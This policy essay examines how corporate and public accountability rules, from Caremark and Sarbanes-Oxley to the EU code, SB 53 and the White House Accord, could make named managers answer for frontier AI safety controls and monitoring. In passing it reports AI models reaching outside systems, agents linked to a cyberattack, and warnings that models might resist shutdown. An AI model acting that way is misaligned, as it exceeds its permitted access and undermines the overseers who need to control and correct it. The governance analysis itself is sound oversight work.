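The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Under the later test, directors are liable for setting up no reporting system at all or for consciously ignoring one they set up, but not for poor judgement alone.

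For two decades, judges dismissed nearly all such claims early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received repeated warnings, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations. Delaware's Supreme Court said that following them did not show the board had tried to oversee the company's most important risk, and let the suit go ahead.

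In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

A January 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report them upwards. At a frontier developer, this duty would probably cover a chief technology officer or a Responsible Scaling Officer. It is less likely to cover the head of a training run, who may not count as an officer.

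The judge dismissed the McDonald's case a few weeks later, after finding no adequate claim against the directors. Directors who aren't at risk of liability themselves can normally decide whether the company should sue an officer, so an officer's duty is hardest to enforce when the board is content with what the officer did.

Anthropic's directors could meet the duty fairly easily on paper. Under the company's scaling policy, the board already receives Risk Reports and quarterly updates, so a shareholder could hardly claim that no reporting system exists. A more promising claim would be that directors read about a serious gap and did nothing. That claim is stronger now that California legally requires compliance with published frameworks, because judges are much more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk.

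Shareholders need evidence to get that far, and in both *Marchand* and the Boeing case they used the companies' own internal records. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to inspect these records, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, so a warning an engineer sent to a manager by chat would now be harder to obtain.

### When Anthropic's executives start signing

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic is the first frontier AI company to trade publicly and that OpenAI is considering a listing in 2027. Executives at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which also develop frontier models, have signed Sarbanes-Oxley certifications for years. None of these three companies publicly names who is responsible for a particular model safeguard, so the Act alone evidently does not lead companies to do so.

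Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a "non-accelerated filer", a category normally exempt from the auditor's opinion under section 404. The exemption will not last, because the category depends partly on how long a company has been reporting. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, far above the $700 million threshold for the largest category. It did not register as an emerging growth company, a status that could have delayed the auditor's opinion for up to five years.

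SEC rules also let a newly listed company leave the section 404 assessment out of its first annual report. Anthropic's financial year ends in December, so unless the SEC changes the rules first, its timetable should be as follows.

| Document | Due | Who answers for it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Already in force | The company, its directors and the officers who signed | Every material statement, including those on safety |
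| Annual report for 2026 | End of March 2027 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, under sections 302 and 906 | The report's accuracy and the company's disclosure controls |
| Annual report for 2027 | End of February 2028 | Management and the auditor, under section 404 | Internal control over financial reporting |

Full attestation therefore begins about 15 months after the listing. Even then, section 404 will cover only the controls that keep the accounts reliable. An auditor would test whether Anthropic records its revenue correctly, but would have no reason to test whether a weapons filter runs on every conversation unless a failure of the filter affected the accounts.

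The certificates also depend on the audit committee, because it receives the executives' reports of deficiencies. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors on its board. However, its audit committee must consist entirely of independent directors within a year of listing.

### How far disclosure controls reach

Disclosure controls go further than section 404 because they cover everything a company must tell investors. In 2021 the SEC fined First American, a property insurance company, nearly $490,000 over a security flaw that had exposed hundreds of millions of customer documents. Its security staff had found the flaw months earlier and not fixed it, but the executives who wrote the company's public statement had never heard about this. The SEC had to prove only that the company had no adequate way of passing such news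 to executives, not that anyone had lied.

OpenAI's leaders likewise learned of the late-May sighting only much later. If OpenAI had been listed, regulators could have asked why.

Anthropic's prospectus contains a good deal of safety information that such controls would have to keep accurate. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The filing also describes the four incidents in which models reached outside systems, and gives the sessions' length as 10 to 34 hours. Someone who ran or reviewed the tests had to give the lawyers those figures.

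Other statements in the prospectus are too cautious to be of much use, because almost nothing could prove them false. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models might resist being shut down. But a company can still mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already occurred. A federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet on that ground in 2021, after Google had found a privacy flaw and kept quiet about it.

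The SEC's staff review a prospectus before a company can sell shares, and they may ask the company to support its claims with evidence, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains. They don't inspect the company's safeguards, and the cover carries a warning that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports and scaling policy on its website, so the executives' certificates don't cover them, but the general law against misleading investors does. A lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds shows where the boundary between the two may lie. After hackers got into the company's products, the SEC sued both SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. In 2024 a judge rejected the SEC's argument that legally required accounting controls include cybersecurity, but let it pursue its claim that a security statement on the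 company's website had been misleading. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025.

Securities law also measures importance by what matters to investors. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If one of its models did $10 million of damage to an unrelated business, the loss could bankrupt that business. But it would equal about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for those six months, and the company might reasonably decide that investors did not need to know. A company whose filters were off for eleven months can also satisfy every disclosure rule by reporting that accurately.

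### A British declaration that goes beyond the accounts

A closer model for safety is Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to many companies listed in London. For financial years starting in January 2026 or later, the board should declare in the annual report whether its material controls were effective on the last day of the year. The declaration covers operational, reporting and compliance controls as well as financial ones. The board should also describe any material control that was not working and how the company is fixing it.

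The board decides which controls are material. The Financial Reporting Council, which writes the code, says in its guidance that these might include controls over new technologies such as AI. A frontier developer under this code could therefore list the check that denies tools to unmonitored models as a material control, and its directors would have to declare each year whether the check worked.

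A board could just as easily leave the check off its list. Under the code's "comply or explain" principle, a company may decline to make the declaration if it gives its reasons. No auditor has to confirm what the board declares. Most companies will publish their first declarations in early 2027, so it is too early to tell whether boards will admit to weaknesses. Rice and Weber's results are a reason to expect that many will not, since the American companies they studied faced stricter rules.

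### Paperwork, blame and silence

An executive who must sign for controls across a large company will want other people to sign first. Many US companies therefore collect sub-certifications, in which each manager vouches for their own area. At a developer, the chief executive might ask for a sub-certification from the head of research, who asks for one from the head of the training run, who asks for one from an engineer. Four people would then have signed, but perhaps only the engineer would have looked at any records. British managers have a similar reason to build up files showing that they took reasonable steps.

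This paperwork is useful if each signature depends on a test. For example, the head of the run could attach a comparison of the workloads that are running with those that are monitored, and the next manager could repeat part of it. Without such evidence, adding signatures mainly spreads the blame across more people.

A chain of signatures may spread accountability downwards. An executive can point to an engineer's signature as proof that the executive acted reasonably, even though the engineer may have had no power to stop the training run. At HealthSouth, the finance chiefs pleaded guilty and the chief executive was acquitted. The SEC's suit over SolarWinds named the security chief but no executive above him. The British regime deals with this better because senior managers who delegate a task stay responsible for overseeing it.

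Safety researchers are right to worry about a loss of candour, because much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's failures comes from its own reports. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found that companies can be punished for candour. Among companies that later corrected their accounts, those that had reported weak controls beforehand were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and lose their managers than those that had not. Executives who have admitted a weakness can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it.

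A listed developer's lawyers will know this when they review the next Risk Report. They might insist on more accuracy, which would help readers, or remove any admission that the law doesn't require. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) predicts that public listings will strengthen the incentive to prevent failures. But Anthropic told investors that pausing training could delay revenue. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests testing whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a missed revenue target. Investors who want a company to avoid accidents may still dislike it reporting near misses.

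A law could protect candour by punishing false or reckless attestations but not the weaknesses that a company reports and repairs. Sarbanes-Oxley already comes close to this, because a company that discloses a material weakness has obeyed section 404, though its shareholders can still sue. The penalties also need to matter to the executives who face them. Khaleej Times puts the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders at nearly $150 billion, or about $21 billion each on average, so a $5 million fine would be trivial for them, unlike prison or a ban from running the company.

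### What a safety attestation would need

The Korea Times argues for rules modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley that would require oversight and independent audits of critical AI safety controls. The proposal is attractive, but financial attestations rely on things AI safety doesn't yet have.

The most important difference from financial reporting is that AI safety lacks agreed criteria. A company's executives don't write the accounting rules that define revenue, and they assess their controls against a framework that COSO wrote. Frontier developers write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, The Next Web reports, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give threat actors significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

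Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, because the old wording was vague. But an executive could now truthfully sign a statement that no model had crossed the threshold, when the same statement might have been false under the old wording. Until an outside body sets the thresholds, whenever a developer changes one, its safety attestation should at least give the result under both the old and new wording.

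The signatories would also need to know what they were signing for. A usable attestation might read "between January and March, all tool-use sessions by models past the cyber threshold sent records to the monitoring system, except the six listed below". It would name the source of the list of sessions and define how serious a gap must be to count as material. The first safety attestations should probably cover only controls like this one, whose failures an auditor can count, and not judgements about how dangerous a model is.

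Executives' statements about controls should also cover a period. Under both Section 404 and Provision 29, companies assess controls as of the last day of the year, which works in accounting partly because auditors also check the whole year's figures. An accurate statement about controls on June 30, 2026 could have left out the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters.

An independent auditor would then need a standard for the work, and someone to inspect the auditor. The PCAOB does this for company accounts, but nobody does it for AI safety. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put $1 billion into expanding independent assessment over five years. That could train more assessors, but someone would still have to decide how many sessions they must sample and when they must refuse to give a favourable opinion. People may also not use outside review when it is available. As of August,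 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of a Risk Report, according to The Next Web.

In finance, when a company corrects its old accounts, everyone can see that its earlier attestation may have been wrong. Rice and Weber's study depended on these corrections. An AI developer whose monitoring failed last year has no general duty to amend what it said at the time. With such a duty, regulators could punish false attestations, and researchers could eventually measure whether signing attestations had improved controls.

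## What do laws and public commitments now demand of developers' managers?

As of December 2026, the European Union's safety rules cover the internal management of frontier developers in more detail than any other safety rules those companies face. The EU's code of practice describes responsibilities for the people who run research and products, while California's main law and the White House Accord let each company decide who does what.

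How much a line manager will notice a law or public commitment depends on whether the company must name someone responsible, whether it must show that its controls work in practice, who checks, and what happens if it fails to comply.

### The European code's four jobs

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models have "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. Its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments, and Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for what.

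Commitment 8 divides the work into four jobs, including oversight and ownership. A committee of the board or another suitable independent body handles oversight. Ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents, belongs to executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. These executives give narrower responsibilities to the operational managers below them, who might each run one research area or one product.

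A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for support and monitoring, and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

This arrangement is very close to the Three Lines Model, and it settles who owns the risk from a training run, which developers' published frameworks leave open. The head of a training run is an operational manager whose work creates systemic risk. If a developer follows this arrangement, that manager owns part of the risk, and the safety team supports and monitors them.

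But the code assigns responsibility for risks, not for individual controls. A developer could make the head of the run responsible for cyberattack risk without putting anyone in charge of the check that stops unmonitored models from using tools.

Commitment 8 also requires the board and senior executives to oversee whether people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing capacity. A manager whose monitoring competes with training for computing capacity could cite this requirement in a budget dispute. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns. These are only examples, so a company could pay its research managers purely for speed without automatically breaking the commitment.

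A signatory has to assign all four jobs. It normally meets the measure if it gives them to the committees and executives described above, but it may divide them differently to suit its structure. Internal and external auditors have a role only "if available". The framework has to describe how the company divides responsibility, but the public may see no more than a summary. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, could therefore know who is responsible for a risk when outsiders do not.

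The code has stronger requirements for checking whether controls operate. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its own framework and record any departures and the reasons for them. It must also keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk so that it can show the AI Office how it kept its commitments. However, the company carries out the yearly assessment itself, so even an honest assessment can miss gaps.

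Signatories to the code must report in more detail after a serious incident. One that learns its model was involved in a serious cyberattack has five days to send the authorities a first report. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so it would have had until July 25 if the code covered the models it was testing. The final report must analyse the cause, including any safeguards that failed, but doesn't have to identify the manager responsible for them.

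### What signing the code commits a developer to

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has the same duties under the Act as a signatory, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Signatories have a more predictable way to show compliance, though following the code does not conclusively prove it.

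Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand information, access models and order recalls. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million. But the company pays the fine, and a head of research who neglected an assigned risk would answer only to their employer.

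To enforce the rules, a regulator also needs enough staff to use its power to ask who owns a risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter could shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice. American courts often look at industry practice when they decide what a reasonable company would have done. A developer that signed the code might therefore struggle to argue in a California court that nobody expects a head of research to be responsible for managing a risk.

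### California

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind the law: the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims.

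SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the developer carries it out. The law does not require the developer to name a responsible person or post, so a paragraph about an advisory committee would probably be enough. The developer must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not have to hire any.

Large developers provide only indirect evidence that their controls operate. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

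The exception is fair to an executive who relied on careful checks that turned out to be wrong. It works less well when nobody checked. If a company sincerely but wrongly reported that its filters run everywhere, the state would have to argue that it was unreasonable to believe this without checking. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no good-faith exception, so the state could still act on the missing filters.

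The attorney general can seek a penalty from the company of up to $1 million for each violation, in proportion to its severity. One million dollars is about 0.006 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. The total could be much larger if a court counted each day as a separate violation, but the law does not settle whether leaving a filter off for three months is one violation or ninety.

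SB 53 does reach individuals through its whistleblower rules. A large developer must offer an anonymous way to report dangers and breaches of the law. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. This gives the board some information that has not passed through the head of the training run.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the launch software and sees colleagues bypass the monitoring check may not fit that description. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect the engineer anyway, because failing to comply with a published framework is now illegal. Still, it is odd that SB 53 gives its clearest protection to safety specialists when other staff may be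 the first to see a control fail.

California passed two more laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that began as plans to regulate the people who check AI. The original SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would originally have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration would help a developer's board find an auditor and complain about a bad one, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to hire an auditor or require research managers to do anything differently.

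According to Ziosi, one choice California faces in implementing SB 53 is how detailed developers' frameworks should be. Officials could make the law more useful without amending it by encouraging developers to list the position responsible for each safeguard. This would also give the attorney general a starting point for investigating a failure.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in both states, as Ziosi notes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made each large developer designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the text much closer to California's, which has more general language about governance. New York therefore came close to requiring developers to name a responsible manager, though "senior personnel" could have meant a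 head of compliance with no control over training runs.

New York is tougher than California in other ways. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the developer pays them.

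Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, so large developers will no longer be able to rely only on assessors they invited. A company that wants a clean first audit should already be keeping dated records of its safeguards and decisions.

An audit could affect line managers even if the law never mentions them. An auditor checking whether monitoring covered every session has to ask someone for the records. If three departments each refer the auditor to another one, the auditor will report that no one is responsible for them. But an auditor who interviews the safety team and not the people who run the models may find very little.

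### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These six companies are half of the twelve developers METR had found to have published safety frameworks. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

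The Accord is a single page. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes the Accord's four "layers of controls and audits", which correspond roughly to the three lines and the board.

| Layer of the Accord | Closest match | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | First line | Which manager keeps each control working |
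| An internal team that makes sure the controls operate as intended and that problems get fixed | Second line or internal audit | Whether the team answers to management or the board |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside the three lines | Who qualifies, what they test and how often |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports | The board | What the committee can do if executives disagree |

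The internal team is the hardest to assign to a line. It is internal audit, the third line, if it only tests the controls and reports to the board, but if it also helps to repair them, it belongs in the second line and can't give independent assurance about its own repairs. The board committee is supposed to receive reports from internal auditors, which suggests that the signatories had something like the third line in mind. But a company could have its existing safety team both test and repair the controls, and say that it had kept its promise.

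Even so, the Accord comes closer to the language of internal control than most developers' frameworks. Three of its layers concern whether controls operate or get repaired, while many frameworks describe only what the controls should be. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already looks much like the fourth layer, but creating such a committee would be a real change for a company without one.

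The Accord sets no deadline for any of this, so unless the law changes, a developer could appoint its first outside auditor in 2029 without clearly breaking its commitment. The Accord also names no control owners and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, and the text states that these steps might one day become law.

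The signatures also differ from those on a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. Five chief executives and OpenAI's president signed promises about what their companies would do. None confirmed that a particular control was working on a particular date, so a later failure would not show that anyone had signed something false.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a light approach that the president characterised as corporate "self-policing". A new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, was created on October 4 and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days later, which would be at the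 start of February 2027.

Public promises can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive the public, and California's suit against OpenAI already challenges the company's safety promises as deceptive, the Associated Press reports. A prosecutor would have more trouble with the Accord, because it promises "robust" controls without setting a date, and their absence would be hard to prove. Such cases also usually target the company rather than its managers. The defendants in the California Attorney General's complaint are two OpenAI organisations and 100 unnamed parties.

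### A standards body without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new standards body for AI safety. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who say the companies hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Such a body could supply the criteria that every instrument so far lacks. An auditor in Illinois will need them, and so will a board committee that wants to know whether its company's monitoring is good enough. The developers know more than anyone about how such systems fail, and they can write a technical standard faster than a legislature can. Private standards have worked in finance, where COSO's framework became part of the legal system for company accounts.

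But three of the companies under audit would set the test here, whereas COSO is not run by the companies that have to pass the audit. The three would have a reason to choose requirements they already meet. The record of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, is not encouraging.

A privately written standard would be more convincing if outsiders had a vote on it and a regulator could reject it. Its most useful requirement for managers would be that each important safeguard have a named owner and a record of when it was working. The developers have not announced whether they will include such a requirement.

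### Should federal law displace state duties?

Congress could replace much of what the states have done. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers developers that train models above the same 10^26 threshold as California's law. As introduced, it would prevent states from adding "new substantive obligations" for these companies on incident reporting, outside audits and risk transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

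That list covers Illinois's audits. The federal law could block them, but that might depend on whether a duty enacted in 2026 and starting in 2028 counts as "new". Internal governance isn't on the list, so a state might still be able to require a named owner for each safeguard. A developer could argue that publishing the owner's job title is a form of risk transparency, and a court would have to decide.

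On November 19, Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. Her version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the proposal's chances, but she has not released the full text.

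The technology industry wants a single set of national rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued on December 1 that conflicting state rules and definitions are costly for companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones. His group estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

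That estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind, so it is poor evidence about safety duties for a handful of frontier developers. The argument about small companies is also weak, since SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Schruers's point about inconsistency is stronger. After the same cyberattack, a developer might have 72 hours to report to New York, five days to the EU and 15 days to California, each with its own definition of an incident. Staff could spend the first week working out which forms to file when they should be repairing a control.

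State lawmakers reply that Congress has been slow and might freeze the rules just as the technology changes. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a House discussion draft's three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel, but he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

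Fiefia also called the states "laboratories of democracy", because they can try different rules and show Congress what works. This argument is less persuasive for frontier developers than for most businesses, because the same few companies operate in California, New York and Illinois. Once Illinois audits them, there will be no similar unaudited companies to compare them with. Researchers could still compare each company before and after 2028.

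Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. A strong federal floor would combine some of the advantages of both sides, but someone would have to decide which law is "more protective". If federal law required an annual audit and a state instead required a named owner for every safeguard, neither requirement would simply be stronger, and ideally a developer would do both.

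The administration has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July on a statement that would treat some of them as overridden. Butler's group, EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the Commission can override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). None of these steps is a statute, so developers should assume that their state duties still apply.

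Political pressure can work where legal authority is doubtful. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. Then a White House office told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

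### Which instruments reach a line manager?

The table shows the laws and public commitments as of December 2026. Where it lists "the company", the duty falls on the developer as a whole, which may but need not assign it to a manager.

| Instrument | Legal force | Outside check on controls | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Voluntary, with fines under the AI Act behind it | External assurance "as appropriate"; the AI Office can ask for records | Heads of research and product, and the operational managers below them, if the developer follows the code's suggested arrangement |
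| California SB 53 | In force | None required; the attorney general can sue | The company, with quarterly staff reports to officers and directors |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed in 2026 | Both began as plans to approve or register outside checkers | Mainly those who check AI |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | A new state office | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty from 2028 | An independent auditor every year | The company, and managers indirectly if auditors ask for their records |
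| White House Accord | None | An external auditor or evaluator of no defined standard | The board and an unspecified internal team |
| Planned standards body | None | Not public | Not public |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill, under revision | Audits, with details unsettled | The company |

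## Are government bodies held to account better than private developers?

Most of these laws and promises bind a company as a whole, but governments demand more of their own managers. In the United States, the head of each federal agency must report every year on whether the agency's controls work. In the United Kingdom, a named official in each department answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending, and can insist that a minister put a questionable order in writing. These duties make public bodies easier to question than frontier developers, but there is much less evidence that they make public bodies better at fixing problems.

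### How a US agency reports on its controls

Congress passed the Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 after several highly publicised control failures, according to *Financial Management* (Steinhoff, 2005), testimony by a senior official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Despite its name, the Act covers an agency's operations as well as its accounts. Steinhoff counts the screening of airline passengers as internal control, so a government body that trained AI models could treat a monitoring check the same way.

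Under the Act, the head of GAO sets the standards for internal control. GAO publishes them in the Green Book, which has the same five components and 17 principles as COSO's framework. The latest edition, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), has new requirements on fraud, improper payments, information security and major changes, and an instruction that managers prioritize preventive controls. Agencies have had only one full fiscal year under it, which ended on September 30, 2026.

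The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to evaluate themselves in Circular A-123, which it rewrote in March (OMB, 2026). Managers assess the controls in their own programmes and report any deficiency to at least the next supervisory level. Senior officials collect the deficiencies and judge whether each of the 17 principles is working. The agency head then signs an assurance statement, which goes into an annual report to the President and Congress.

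The circular has three model statements. In the first, the agency head gives reasonable assurance that controls were working on September 30. In the second, the agency head gives the same assurance except for a list of material weaknesses. In the third, the agency head says they cannot give any assurance. If there are material weaknesses, the report must also summarise what the agency is doing about them and when it expects to finish.

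Agency heads have a good deal of discretion over which weaknesses to report. OMB keeps the accountants' test of a material weakness for financial statements, but for operations, a material weakness is generally whatever the agency head considers serious enough to report outside the agency. The main limit is that the agency must report one if any of the five components of internal control isn't working. A developer's chief executive would have similar discretion if a safety attestation copied the operations definition.

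The circular makes every federal employee responsible for carrying out internal control, so an investigator has no particular person to question. It is more specific after a failure, when the agency must record who must fix the problem and by what date. An agency also stays responsible for risks in work it contracts out. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have blamed the outside partner that built its hacking tests.

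Each large agency also has an inspector general, who audits it from within but reports to Congress as well as to the agency head. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem can write to the agency head, who must forward the letter to Congress within seven days. GAO audits agencies from outside and has a legal right to their records.

### The official who answers to Parliament

In Britain, the Treasury appoints the most senior civil servant in each department, usually called the permanent secretary, as its accounting officer. The Treasury requires that there be no gap between one accounting officer and the next (HM Treasury, 2013), and it publishes a list of them. In September 2025 it listed Emran Mian for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the government's AI Security Institute. Outsiders can therefore look up who answers for the institute's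 spending, but they can't look up who keeps a particular safeguard working at the companies whose models it tests.

The accounting officer must make sure that spending has legal authority, meets Parliament's standards of conduct, gives value for money and can achieve its purpose. Every year the officer signs the department's accounts and a governance statement, which describes how the department managed its risks and where its controls fell short.

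The National Audit Office (NAO) then audits the accounts. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons, and its staff have a legal right to see departments' documents. The NAO also investigates whether departments spend money well, though it cannot question the merits of a policy. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs chaired by an opposition member, uses the NAO's reports to question accounting officers in public. The government must reply to the committee's recommendations but can reject them.

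According to the government's collection *Ministerial Directions*, an accounting officer who can't defend something a minister wants to do should first raise the problem with the minister, to see whether they can resolve it. If the minister decides to go ahead anyway, the official should ask for a formal written direction. In Northern Ireland, which has a similar system, the Department of Finance's *Ministerial Directions* gives the "acid test" as whether the official could justify the activity if asked to defend it.

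The accounting officer has to carry out the direction. The officer also sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who normally passes them to the Public Accounts Committee. The committee does not blame the officer for the decision. Since 2011 the government has published directions unless there is a reason to keep them confidential.

### The Rwanda direction

Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, used this procedure in April 2022, when the home secretary, Priti Patel, wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. The policy would be expensive and could give value for money only if it deterred enough other people from crossing the English Channel in small boats.

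In a letter dated April 13, Rycroft told Patel that the evidence for a deterrent effect was "highly uncertain". He wrote that he lacked the evidence to conclude that the policy would be worth the money, though he did not claim that it would fail, and asked for a direction. Patel gave the direction the same day, replying that it would be imprudent to delay the policy merely because nobody could model its effects precisely. The government announced the agreement with Rwanda on April 14 and published both letters two days later.

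Anyone could then see who had objected, on what grounds, and who had overruled the objection. No frontier developer has published a similar exchange about releasing a model. But the letters did not stop the policy, and the public learned much less about what happened next. In late 2023, MPs on two committees had to press Rycroft to say how much more the Home Office had paid Rwanda. The NAO published a fuller account of the costs in March 2024.

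A new government cancelled the scheme in July 2024 and put its cost at about £700 million. Only four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily. The outcome does not quite prove Rycroft right, because the courts blocked the flights before the deterrent could be properly tested.

Publication can also come too late to matter. In 2015 ministers overruled the Cabinet Office's accounting officer and gave £3 million to Kids Company, a struggling children's charity. The charity closed that August, days after receiving the money.

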